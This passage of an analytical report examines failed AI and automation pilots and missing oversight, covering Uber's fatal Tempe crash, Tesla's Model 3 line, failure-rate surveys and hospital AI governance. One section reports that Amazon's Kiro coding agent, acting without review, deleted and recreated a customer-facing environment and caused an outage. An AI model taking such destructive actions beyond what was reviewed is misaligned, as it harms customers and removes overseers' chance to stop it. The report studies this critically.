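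The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time. The road was better lit than it looks in the dashcam video. When police recreated the scene at night, an officer driving slowly towards it could see a person with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

Vasquez had completed three weeks of training and had travelled the route 73 times with the software in control. She had no disciplinary record at Uber and had won a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Investigators found no sign of tiredness or intoxication, though nobody gave her a drug test.

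### Why people watch reliable machines badly

Psychologists call the problem automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less closely than one should. It is related to automation bias, but automation bias can affect people even when they are looking at the evidence, and Vasquez wasn't looking. The NTSB cites studies that found complacency in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial control rooms, and it also linked complacency to the grounding of a passenger ship.

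The studies also found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. This makes sense because when a machine seldom fails, nothing bad usually happens whether or not the operator is watching. About 23 minutes before the crash, Vasquez looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. At the speed limit, the car would have covered a third of a mile in that time, and nothing happened to discourage her from looking away again.

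Nineteen minutes before the crash, the software sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and the operator took the wheel three seconds later. But an operator who responds well to alarms can still be poor at noticing failures that don't trigger one. In the crash, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Volvo's warning would have come 2.5 seconds before impact, which might also have been too late for someone who had needed three seconds to react, so the loss of automatic braking mattered more than the loss of the warning.

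A more reliable machine can be safer overall even though people watch it less carefully. Suppose one test car makes a dangerous error every hour and its operator misses 5% of them, or 50 in 1,000 hours. A better car makes such an error once every 100 hours, but its operator has become complacent and misses 30%, or three in 1,000 hours. The second car is much safer, but if its makers assumed that operators would still miss only 5%, its operator misses six times as many errors as they expected.

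Vasquez chose to stream a television show while supervising a two-tonne car, although Uber's rules forbade operators to use phones. The NTSB calls her behaviour deliberate, and it also calls long distraction a typical effect of complacency. Both descriptions can be true, because people are more likely to break a rule about paying attention when there seems to be nothing to pay attention to. Uber also had evidence that other operators broke the phone rule, because it caught 18 doing so between April 2017 and February 2018, although it rarely checked.

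### Why nobody noticed

Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. One watched the road, and the other sat in the passenger seat and used a laptop to note anything unusual the car did. Uber then fitted a tablet that made the notes quicker to enter, and it gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat, which let it put more cars on the road. But the sole operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

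If two people each look away a third of the time, independently, both are looking away a ninth of the time. Real colleagues aren't independent, since each may rely on the other to watch. The one with the laptop would also often have been looking at the screen. But having a colleague in the next seat would deter most people from watching television at work.

Uber could have used the camera that filmed the operator to replace some of this supervision. Supervisors told investigators they rarely looked at the videos, and Uber said it usually spot-checked them only after someone reported a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a video of Vasquez before the crash.

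Catching operators who used their phones would have been much easier than finding rare errors in clinical notes. If an operator uses her phone on one shift in five, a supervisor who checks 14 of her shifts, picked at random, has a 95% chance of catching her at least once. The Tempe centre had 254 operators and 16 supervisors, or about 16 operators per supervisor. At five minutes a shift, each supervisor would have needed about 19 hours to check 14 shifts for each operator. Five minutes might miss someone who only glances at a phone, but Vasquez looked down so often on the night of the crash that almost any five minutes of the drive would probably have been enough to catch her.

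The division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no experience in that role. The division did little to put several of its rules into practice. The ban on phones was part of a general booklet that operators didn't have to sign. Uber didn't drug-test Vasquez when it hired her, while she worked there or after the crash, although its own policy required it.

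Robbie Miller, a manager in the group that ran Uber's tests, emailed a warning to the head of the division, other executives and lawyers on 13 March, five days before the crash. According to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018), he wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". He blamed both the technology and the operators. He also asked Uber to put a second person back in each car, as Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reported. Fortune (2018) noted that The Information, which first published the email, had checked its claims with current and former employees.

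Miller's account sounds worse than Uber's records, which list 37 crashes and incidents in the year and a half before Herzberg's death, including 33 in which another vehicle hit the test car. But those records cover only cars that were driving themselves, and Miller may also have counted damage that occurred while people were driving. His email shows that someone inside Uber had identified the missing second operator as a danger before the crash. It doesn't prove that executives ignored him, because five days was a short time to change a whole programme.

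### What Uber changed

Uber stopped its road tests everywhere the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. In December 2018, Uber resumed testing on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph.

By then the software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it allowed for pedestrians who cross anywhere. Uber had removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard to soften a collision it couldn't avoid. It had also changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, which suggests the original conflict could have been solved. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the time of the actual impact and avoided Herzberg. The test was easy to pass because the engineers already knew what had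 gone wrong in that crash.

Uber also put a second person back in each car. A new camera sounded a chime when the operator looked away from the road for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. The company set up a safety department independent of the engineers and let any employee ask for testing to stop because of a safety concern. The NTSB did not describe any such arrangement from before the crash.

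Uber reported that removing the one-second delay did not increase the car's unnecessary emergency stops, but the car was driving at 25 mph, which leaves more time to react than 45 mph. Uber expected to take until about 2024 to put a full safety management system in place. It sold its self-driving division to Aurora in December 2020 (Chapman and Hull, *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*, 2020), so nobody can say how well Uber's finished system would have worked.

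### Who was held responsible

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with their complacency. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's lax oversight of testing as contributing causes. Herzberg's blood contained a high level of methamphetamine, which may have affected her judgement. The NTSB does not decide legal liability, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

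Vasquez was the only person convicted. A prosecutor from neighbouring Yavapai County took the case because Tempe's own county had a potential conflict of interest, and cleared Uber of criminal liability in March 2019 (WAMC, 2019). The prosecutor didn't explain in the letter why there was "no basis for criminal liability" (Jones Day, 2019). Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Her lawyers said the television show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work phone on which Uber employees exchanged messages. The NTSB concluded that she was looking at her own phone.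 She wasn't watching the road in either account, but if her lawyers were right, Uber's own messages helped distract her.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect a backup driver to respond instantly. By the NTSB's estimate, an attentive driver wouldn't have needed to respond instantly, which partly answers the question. The Uber driver's lawyer argued in court that with one person in the car, a crash was only a matter of time. That argument is harder to answer, because Uber had given a single person a task that people are known to do badly and had taken away most of what might have helped her do it.

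### Tesla's Model 3 production line

Tesla's Model 3 assembly line, another well-known industrial failure from 2017 and 2018, was a full production line rather than a pilot, and there is little sign that AI was to blame. It failed because it was too slow, at first building less than half of the 5,000 cars a week that Tesla wanted in 2018, according to *Tesla's problem*, an article from the Swiss business school IMD.

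In April 2018, Tesla CEO Elon Musk admitted that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake", as quoted by Korosec (2018) in *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'*. Less than a year earlier, he had boasted that Tesla's robots would give it an advantage over established carmakers. The factory had used a complicated network of conveyor belts to move parts. In an interview quoted by Business Standard, Musk said that the network didn't work and that Tesla had removed all of it.

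Tesla's *TSLA Update Letter 2018 1Q* (2018) located the problems in parts of the battery module line, part of the system that moved materials, and two steps of final assembly. Tesla brought people back at these points and made the work manual or partly manual. One of the machines, known as "Fluffer Bot", laid fibreglass mats on top of battery packs, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Q1 2018 Report* (2018). Musk gave it as an example of the "pretty silly things" that Tesla had automated.

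Soft mats are difficult for an unattended automated line to handle because they bend, slip and never lie quite the same way twice. A worker who picks one up badly sees the problem and tries again. A robot that repeats a fixed movement may put the mat down crooked or drop it, and unless its designers foresaw the fault, the line stops until somebody comes to fix it. When each step depends on the one before, one unreliable machine can hold up all the others.

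Automation worked well elsewhere in the factory. In its *TSLA Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), Tesla said its almost entirely automated body shop could already make more than 3,000 cars a week, and that a fully automated section of the battery module line had reached the same rate. These are Tesla's own figures, given to investors at a difficult time. In its *TSLA Update Letter 2018 2Q* (2018), the company was still concerned about the main assembly line, which it expected to limit production unless it fixed certain problems. Tesla called the use of more workers temporary and said it still intended to automate these steps fully.

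IMD describes the episode as evidence that people adapt to change better than AI does. That may be true, but the machines in Tesla's own account are robots and conveyor belts, and nothing in it suggests that they used software that learned from data. Some of the robots may have used cameras with a degree of machine learning, but the failures Tesla described are those of conventional automation, which has had trouble with soft or irregular parts for decades. The case supports the narrower point that Tesla could bring people back because the work was still simple enough to do by hand. That would have been much harder if the parts had been too heavy or the steps too fast.

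### The outage at Amazon's cloud service

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies, stopped working. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, which can carry out commands as well as suggest them, change a system that customers used. According to The Standard's summary of the report, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. This happened in the operation of a computing service, not in a factory, and Amazon has not described the case as a pilot.

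The Financial Times relied on unnamed employees. A senior one, whom The Stack quoted, said engineers had let the agent fix a problem "without intervention" and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, and that nobody else had to approve their changes.

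Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a role with the wrong access settings, and said the same problem could have happened with any tool or with manual commands. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. The Financial Times had reported at least two outages involving AI tools, but Amazon called the claim about a second one "entirely false".

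The two accounts of the December event differ less than they seem to, because Amazon's statement doesn't deny that Kiro made the change. Amazon argues that the agent could do so only because somebody had given the engineer's role too much access. That argument is sound but incomplete. Narrower permissions would have blocked the command to delete the environment, whether a person or an agent had issued it. But a person with the same permissions might have stopped to think before deleting a working system, or asked a colleague. GeekWire notes that many people took the story as an example of the risks of AI agents, and of how hard it is to say who is responsible when one goes wrong. Too much access and too little review are both more dangerous when an engineer hands a task to an agent, because nobody may look at a step until the agent has carried it out.

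Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to the production systems that customers use. The Stack points out that the company didn't define "peer" or say whether the rule covers access by an agent. If the reviewer approves only the engineer's login, the agent could still make the same deletion afterwards. The reviewer has to see the exact command to have a chance to object to it. Even then, if an agent proposes hundreds of commands a day, the reviewer may start approving them without reading them.

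No outside investigator has published an account of the outage, so there is no independent way to confirm how long it lasted, whether there was a second one, or what Kiro was told to do. The harm seems to have been small, since being unable to check a bill for some hours is an inconvenience. The same mistake in a system that stores data could have done far more harm.

### Why the industrial record is thin

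No failed AI pilot in a factory, mine, power plant or warehouse in 2025 or 2026 seems to have had a public investigation comparable to the one in Tempe. This is weak evidence that such failures are rare, because companies seldom have to report a failed pilot that injures nobody. Publicly funded hospitals and health agencies have auditors and inspectors who publish their findings, and doctors describe their experience in medical journals. A manufacturer testing a system on its own premises usually has no such auditors or journal articles, and it has good reasons to keep quiet because a failure could worry its customers and help its competitors.

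Uber's 37 earlier incidents, Tesla's Fluffer Bot and Amazon's deleted environment would probably have remained internal if other events had not made them public. The NTSB investigated Uber because a pedestrian had died on a public road. Tesla had to explain to shareholders why it was building so few cars. Amazon published its account only after employees had talked to a newspaper.

Even on public roads, companies didn't have to disclose much. Arizona didn't require Uber to apply for permission to test in Tempe. Less than three weeks before the crash, the governor signed an order requiring companies to submit a written safety statement, but only if they tested cars with nobody inside. Uber had an operator in the car, so it didn't have to file one. The state treated her presence as a safeguard without asking whether Uber made sure she was watching.

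The federal road safety agency asked developers for safety reports but didn't require them. By late 2019, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test self-driving vehicles in California alone. Uber submitted its first report in November 2018, almost eight months after Herzberg's death. The NTSB recommended that the agency require the reports and evaluate them.

A factory pilot usually attracts less attention than a self-driving car on a public street. Suppose a manufacturer installs an AI camera to inspect parts, finds after two months that it rejects one good part in ten, and goes back to human inspectors. Nobody has been hurt and the cost is too small to mention to shareholders, so the next company to buy the camera will have to discover the problem for itself.

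## Was missing oversight the cause, or would these pilots have failed anyway?

Oversight would probably have prevented the harm in some of these cases, but other projects would have failed no matter how closely people supervised them. The failure rates people cite can't show which is more common, because they measure different things and none separates projects with oversight from those without it.

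### Where the failure rates come from

Journalists and consultants often repeat that more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other technology projects. They usually credit *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, which did not measure this rate. RAND interviewed people about why projects fail, and such interviews can't show how often they do. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* attributes the rate to research that RAND cited. As people repeated the number, it came to look more exact, and MyBusinessFuture, a business website, credits RAND with a failure rate of 80.3%.

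An older version of the claim gives a rate of 85% and is attributed to the research firm Gartner. Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* suggests it came from a misreading of a 2018 press release, in which Gartner predicted that 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" through 2022 because of bias. That was a forecast rather than a count, and a project can produce errors without failing. For example, every AI scribe that Ontario approved made errors when tested, and doctors can still buy them.

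The most dramatic failure rate, 95%, comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT NANDA, a research project linked to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to PPC Land's *MIT reveals 95% of GenAI initiatives fail*, the researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and examined more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. They found that 60% of organisations had evaluated AI tools built for a specific business task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into production. A tool counted as a success if its users or executives judged that it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit.

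The podcast host Robert Wiblin (2026) points out that if 20% of organisations ran pilots and 5% succeeded, one in four of those that tried succeeded. Most of the other 95% had therefore never run a pilot. The original report is confusing on this point because it presents the 5% as a share of organisations in one place and as a share of pilots in another.

The sample was also very small. Wiblin estimates that the 5% represents two or three of the 52 organisations. If it was three, the true share could plausibly be between about 1% and 16%. If ten organisations had run pilots and three had succeeded, the success rate among pilots could be between 7% and 65%. MIT NANDA acknowledges that its figures are "directionally accurate" rather than precise. It also reports that about 83% of pilots of general chatbots led to wider use, which received far less attention.

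S&P Global, a financial information company, published the figures with the clearest origin. *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) draws on the company's survey of 1,006 mid-level and senior professionals in North America and Europe. On average, respondents said their organisation abandoned 46% of its AI projects in proof of concept (an early trial of whether an idea works) before production. The share of companies that abandoned most of their AI projects rose from 17% to 42% in a year. Respondents answered in October and November 2024, so the figures describe older projects than the publication date suggests.

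Abandoning a project can be the right decision. Suppose two hospitals each try ten AI tools, four of them unsafe. One hospital tests all ten and drops the unsafe ones, while the other puts all ten into use without testing. By S&P Global's measure, the first hospital abandoned 40% of its projects and the second none, so better oversight would look like a higher failure rate.

### The 70–80% for healthcare and manufacturing

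The rate people often give for healthcare is harder to trace. Dhar, Singh and Manikonda (2026), in *From Single Chatbots to Governed Agent Ecosystems*, write that 70–80% of healthcare AI pilots never get beyond the pilot phase, and attribute this to "multiple independent analyses". They cite three works: their own earlier paper, a general review of medical technology, and a study of clinical specialists' views on the future of AI. Judging by their titles, none is a count of pilots. All three authors hold senior posts at Instil-it, an Indian company, and present their framework for hospital AI as a way to make fewer pilots fail.

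*The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses the same 70–80% range for the fall in expected returns when hospitals reduce diagnostic tools to a limited advisory role, and again for the time that customer-service AI saves in early tests. Neither figure is a failure rate, though a careless reader could easily mistake the first for one.

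People also quote a 70–80% failure rate for manufacturing, but it doesn't seem to come from a count of factory pilots. The nearest figure comes from a survey by HFS Research and Mindsprint, an IT services firm, which covered manufacturing together with healthcare, retail and finance. TechObserver reports that only 10–15% of AI initiatives in that survey had reached large-scale deployment, but the rest may include new pilots that nobody had yet decided to stop or extend. In the same year, *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), by the consultancy ISG, found 31% of AI uses in full production, but it counted only uses that companies had made a priority.

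### Newer figures

Figures from more recent surveys vary just as much. MyBusinessFuture reports that one in five projects fails outright and that 57% of IT infrastructure and operations managers have had at least one failure. These two figures are compatible, because a manager with four projects, each with a one-in-five chance of failing, has a 59% chance of seeing at least one fail (1 − 0.8⁴). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 80% of respondents said that AI had made them more productive. This is consistent with a high failure rate for pilots, because an employee may work faster with a chatbot while the company's own AI project fails.

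Many of these organisations sell advice or products that a high failure rate makes more attractive, though this doesn't make their numbers wrong. Gartner, McKinsey and ISG sell advice on technology. According to Wiblin, all four people who wrote the MIT NANDA report were developing or selling AI agents, the kind of product the report recommends.

To measure failures due to missing oversight, a survey would have to record which oversight functions each project had and how the project ended. S&P Global came closest. It found that companies with below-average failure rates were over ten percentage points more likely to consider compliance and risk when choosing projects, and that the companies that performed best had more mature monitoring. Better oversight may have helped them, but companies with more money and experience may simply do better at both oversight and the projects themselves. Considering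 risk when choosing a project is also different from having somebody check its output.

### What RAND's interviews found

RAND's researchers interviewed data scientists and engineers who had built AI models in companies or universities to find out why projects fail. ITPro reports that they interviewed 65 people, and Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* reports that more than 50 were from industry.

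RAND grouped the causes from the industry interviews under five headings: failures that began with leaders, failures that began with technical staff, problems with data, too little investment in infrastructure, and technology that was too immature for the task. Many leaders were not prepared for the time and cost of acquiring and cleaning their organisation's data. RAND advised leaders to focus on the problem rather than the technology, and to be ready to commit each team to a specific problem for at least a year.

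Missing oversight is not one of the five causes. This is some evidence that it isn't a main reason projects are abandoned, but weak evidence about whether it leads to harm. A project that runs out of usable data never produces output for a reviewer to check. Many of the people who could describe a failure of oversight, such as nurses, safety managers and the operators of test cars, were outside the study because they don't build AI models. Engineers may also notice their managers' mistakes more readily than their own.

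Two of RAND's causes also overlap with oversight. A good local test can reveal that a technology is immature before anyone depends on it, and infrastructure can include tools for monitoring a model after launch. An engineer might therefore blame the technology for a failure that an auditor would blame on the lack of a test.

Other organisations name different main causes. S&P Global Market Intelligence (2024) put poor data and tight budgets first, while Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* blames badly chosen uses that bring little business value. MIT NANDA calls it a myth that data, risk or model quality is the main obstacle. It blames tools that don't learn from feedback, meaning software that forgets a user's corrections, which is a different problem from having no one to report an error to. The HFS and Mindsprint survey does list "weak governance", but that could mean anything from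 budget approval to checking an AI's answers.

### The cases side by side

The individual cases provide better evidence about oversight than the surveys do, because they show how particular errors got through.

| Case | Status | Sense of failure | Missing or weak oversight | Who found the problem | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model | Full deployment, still in use at some hospitals | Serious error: missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan | Local test before purchase | University researchers | Epic released a new version |
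| Ontario's AI scribes | Full deployment, still on sale | Serious errors in the purchasing test | No pass mark for accuracy, no proof that doctors read the notes | Auditor General | Agency promised minimum scores in future |
| Google's eye screening in Thailand | Field study | Did part of its job: rejected a fifth of images | None evident | Google's own researchers | Google published the findings |
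| Watson at MD Anderson | Development project, never in routine care | Abandoned after $62.1 million | Normal internal approval, apparently a stop rule | University auditors, who examined procurement only | Project on hold from late 2016 |
| WISeR | Pilot, still running | Long delays, some apparently wrong denials | Full test before launch, public data on wrong denials | Doctors, a contractor and CMS | CMS demanded corrective action |
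| nH Predict | Routine use | Wrongful denials, according to a lawsuit | Reviewers' authority, according to the lawsuit | Patients' families | Judge let part of the case proceed |
| VA chat tools | General use | No documented harm | Local test, error channel, monitoring, stop rule | Inspector General | VA promised safeguards by April 2027 |
| Tessa | Public service | Dangerous dieting advice, then abandoned | Monitoring, notice of software changes | An outside user | Withdrawal about a day later |
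| Sentri7 at Erlanger | Routine use | Missed signs of drug theft | Unclear | The nurse's colleagues | Hospital audit, disciplinary order |
| Uber's test cars | Pilot | A death, later abandoned | Test for jaywalkers, attentive reviewer, monitoring of operators | Federal investigators | Redesign, then sale |
| Tesla's Model 3 line | Full production, probably not an AI failure | Too slow | None evident | Tesla | Workers replaced some machines |
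| Amazon's Kiro agent | Routine operations | Outage, reportedly of 13 hours | Reviewer for the agent's commands | Employees, through a newspaper | Mandatory peer review |

In most cases, the people who exposed the problem were not the ones responsible for supervising the system.

### Would the missing function have caught the fault?

For each case, one can ask whether the missing oversight function would have prevented the failure. Somebody would have had to notice the fault and act on it before the harm occurred. If a test has an 80% chance of exposing a fault and the organisation has a 50% chance of acting on a bad result, the test has only a 40% chance of preventing the failure.

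Missing oversight was probably the cause of Uber's fatal crash. Testing the software on jaywalkers and randomly checking the in-car video would probably have exposed both the software's fault and the inattentive operators. Uber could also have acted on the results, since it fixed the main software faults within nine months of the crash. With this oversight, its self-driving division might still have been sold, but Elaine Herzberg would probably have survived.

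Missing oversight was probably a cause of Tessa's failure too, because regular test questions could have revealed the new advice and the association acted quickly once it knew. If the newspaper's account is right, an engineer at Amazon who read the command to delete a working environment would probably have objected.

Michigan's researchers found the Epic Sepsis Model's fault by testing it locally, but their own hospital went on using the model for more than three years. Ontario also had its test results before it approved any AI scribes. A rule against wrong drug names would have excluded 12 of the 20 approved products, and a rule against any error would have excluded them all. These organisations lacked a way to decide what to do about bad test results.

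In WISeR, a rule against launching untested software would have prevented at least some of the delays in Ohio. Rereading a sample of denials would have caught some of the wrong ones, but nobody knows how many denials were wrong.

In other cases, it is unclear whether missing oversight was the cause. VA's chat tools have caused no known harm, and the claims about nH Predict remain unproven. At Erlanger, manual checks would probably have caught some of the thefts but not all.

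Oversight would probably not have saved Watson at MD Anderson, because checking its advice would not have made it work with the hospital's new records system. A stop rule might have reduced the cost, but the project would still have failed. Tesla's managers could see how few cars it was making, so they didn't need better oversight to discover that its robots struggled with soft mats. In Thailand, researchers were already watching the system closely, but that didn't fix the slow internet or the rooms that were too bright.

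Oversight can prevent harm even when the pilot still fails, sometimes by ending the pilot early. A hospital that wants fewer harmful errors should therefore be prepared to abandon more projects.

### Rival causes

The simplest rival explanation is that the model was weak. If Epic's original model had been as accurate as the company's figures suggested, skipping a local test would have done no harm. But if hospitals had tested the model and refused to use it, its weakness would have done no harm either. The failure required both a weak model and a lack of local testing, so it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the blame. It makes more sense to ask which one the hospitals could have changed, and that was the testing, since they couldn't rebuild Epic's model.

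Human checking can't make a weak AI system good at its job. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues describe a system that took drive-through orders at McDonald's. The company shut it down after several years of work with IBM. In one video, the system added 260 Chicken McNuggets to an order. A customer can notice that mistake without training, but noticing it doesn't help the system understand the next customer.

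Poor data can weaken a model and mislead the people who test it. A hospital that tested Epic's model against the company's own definition of sepsis would have repeated Epic's mistake and got a reassuring result. Oversight helps with bad data only if reviewers have more reliable information to check against, such as a patient's full record or a recording of the visit.

Other projects try to solve the wrong problem, or produce software that works but doesn't suit its intended users. MIT NANDA describes a corporate lawyer whose organisation had spent $50,000 on a specialised contract analysis tool. She kept using ChatGPT for drafts because she could guide it, while the tool produced rigid summaries. A reviewer could have confirmed that every summary was correct without making the tool any more useful to her.

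Stanford HAI's *Why corporate AI projects succeed or fail* describes a field study in which Arvind Karunakaran and two colleagues spent four years observing software developers at a multinational fashion company. Karunakaran suspects that many failures begin in the earliest contact between developers and the employees they are building for, long before there is any output to review. The study covers only one company, in an industry where a bad prediction rarely injures anyone, but the researchers could watch projects go wrong instead of relying on people's memories.

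A local test can miss a poor fit because it compares the output with correct answers. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues reviewed 84 papers on the evaluation of AI agents and similar systems. Of these papers, 83% covered technical measures such as accuracy, but only 30% covered human factors such as trust and ease of use, and 5% covered performance over time. The review did not include companies' private tests. Still, a hospital that copied the methods common in these papers could test a tool thoroughly and learn little about whether its nurses would use it.

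Bad incentives can weaken oversight. WISeR's reviewers work for companies that can earn more when a denial stands, and hiring more reviewers would not remove that conflict. Ontario's scoring gave vendors little reason to compete on accuracy. The organisation running each programme could have changed the incentive, which would probably have helped more than adding more checks.

### The selection problem

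Almost every harmful case in the table lacked some oversight function. This may be weaker evidence that missing oversight causes harm than it seems, because the pattern could also reflect which failures become public. A search for failures of unsupervised AI will also find only cases that lacked supervision.

Suppose 1,000 organisations each run one AI pilot, 500 with good oversight and 500 without, and 100 pilots fail in each group. Organisations with oversight usually catch the problem early and fix it quietly, so only two of their failures become public. Without oversight, problems grow until somebody outside notices, and ten failures become public. Ten of the 12 known failures then come from pilots without oversight, even though oversight made no difference to how often pilots failed.

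The bias can also hide the benefit of oversight. Suppose pilots without oversight fail twice as often as pilots with good oversight, with 200 failures compared to 100. If the pilots without oversight also keep no records, perhaps only two of their 200 failures become known, compared with five of the other 100. Five of the seven known failures would then come from pilots with good oversight, and oversight would look useless or even harmful.

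In general, three ratios determine the mix of known failures:

known failures without oversight ÷ known failures with oversight = (*N*₀ ÷ *N*₁) × (*f*₀ ÷ *f*₁) × (*r*₀ ÷ *r*₁)

Here *N* is the number of pilots, *f* is the share that fail and *r* is the share of failures that become public, with 0 for pilots without oversight and 1 for pilots with it. The middle ratio is the effect of oversight on failure, but researchers can get only the product of all three ratios from known cases. To isolate the middle one, they would need to know how many pilots run without oversight and how many of those go well.

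Pilots that go well without oversight leave almost no public record. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. If Uber had ended its tests a month earlier, outsiders would have had little reason to ask what its operators were watching. Investigators who start from an accident also look for missing safeguards and usually find some, but they seldom examine companies that had the same gaps and no accident.

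The audits of Ontario's AI scribes and the VA's chat tools are less vulnerable to this problem, because neither depended on a known injury. Both found serious gaps in oversight but documented no harm to patients. Missing oversight may often do no damage, at least for a while, or the audits may have missed harm, since neither report describes a search of patients' charts for AI errors that had caused it.

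## Why do organisations start without oversight?

Organisations often start an AI project without oversight because nobody has the job or the budget to check the system. The problem can be worse when pilots do not go through the usual review or buyers rely on the vendor's tests. Managers may also set a launch date before they know what the system must do, or count the savings before they count the cost of checking. The evidence comes mostly from hospitals and is much stronger for some of these causes than for others.

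### How many hospitals test their models

According to the University of Minnesota, a 2025 study in Health Affairs by Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, which estimate things like a patient's risk of sepsis or chance of missing an appointment. Of those that did, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data, but only 44% had tested them for bias, meaning whether a model makes more errors for some groups of patients than for others.

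*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed the next year's survey. The last three columns of the table show what share of hospitals with predictive models had checked all or most of those models.

| Hospitals in 2024 | Use predictive models | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias | Monitored after launch |
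|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Under 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| For-profit | 69% | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 53% | 43% | 48% |

Testing became more common overall, but not at independent hospitals. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that had tested most of their models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% in multi-hospital systems and fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals. The drop may be due to chance, but the gap between the two groups grew from 22 to 35 percentage points. Nong and colleagues had already found more testing at hospitals with high operating margins, and warned of a "growing digital divide", as Healthcare Dive reported.

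But lack of money can't be the whole explanation. Independent hospitals test less, but they also use fewer models. About 22% of all independent hospitals had predictive models and could not say that they had tested most of them for accuracy (59% of 37%). The figure for hospitals in larger systems was 21% (24% of 86%), although these hospitals can usually share staff and costs.

The survey probably overstates how much testing takes place. Only about half of the hospitals replied, and nobody checked their answers. A hospital could also count a test on data from other hospitals in its system, although the right threshold for a sepsis alarm can differ greatly between hospitals.

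### Checking has no owner or budget

In the 2024 survey, 97% of hospitals named at least one person or group responsible for evaluating their models, and 74% named more than one. Yet 15% didn't know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether anyone had tested them for bias. The survey went to each hospital's chief executive, with a request that the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT complete it. If that person doesn't know whether a test took place, the hospital is unlikely to be acting on any results.

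When several groups share responsibility for oversight, one may catch what another misses, but each may also assume that another is doing the work.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 46.7% of hospitals with predictive models did all three checks for most or all of their models, while 32.6% did none of them for most models. Only about a fifth were in between. If hospitals decided case by case which checks a model needed, more of them would probably be in between. The pattern suggests that some hospitals have people whose job is to check AI and others don't.

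*Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) draws on interviews with 21 experts, including clinicians, computer scientists and lawyers. It concludes that health systems define AI monitoring poorly, do it inconsistently and undervalue it. The researchers found some of the experts through other participants' recommendations, so the study can describe the problem but not measure how common it is.

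The work of oversight often falls to people who already have another job. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, describe a government hospital in Southeast Asia where representatives of each department had to update the content of a chatbot that gave staff information, on top of their normal duties. A systematic review, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, lists lack of time, money and trained staff among the main barriers to governing AI in hospitals. It adds that the studies it covers don't prove that these shortages cause the other gaps in governance.

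### Why a committee may have little power

Two-thirds of hospitals with predictive models have a committee or task force responsible for evaluating them. But in the 2024 survey only 55% named a senior executive among those responsible, and 41% named IT staff. A committee without executives or IT staff can approve a tool but be unable to change anything the tool depends on.

Suppose a hospital's AI committee approves an AI scribe on condition that somebody compares 200 notes a month with the recordings. At five minutes a note, this takes about 17 hours a month. The committee has no staff, so it must ask a clinical department head who is already short of nurses. To keep the recordings, it needs a clause in the contract, which the purchasing department has already signed. It also wants every AI-written note labelled, which only the IT department and the vendor can do. All of these parties can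 refuse or delay without breaking a rule, because the committee's formal power ended when it approved the scribe.

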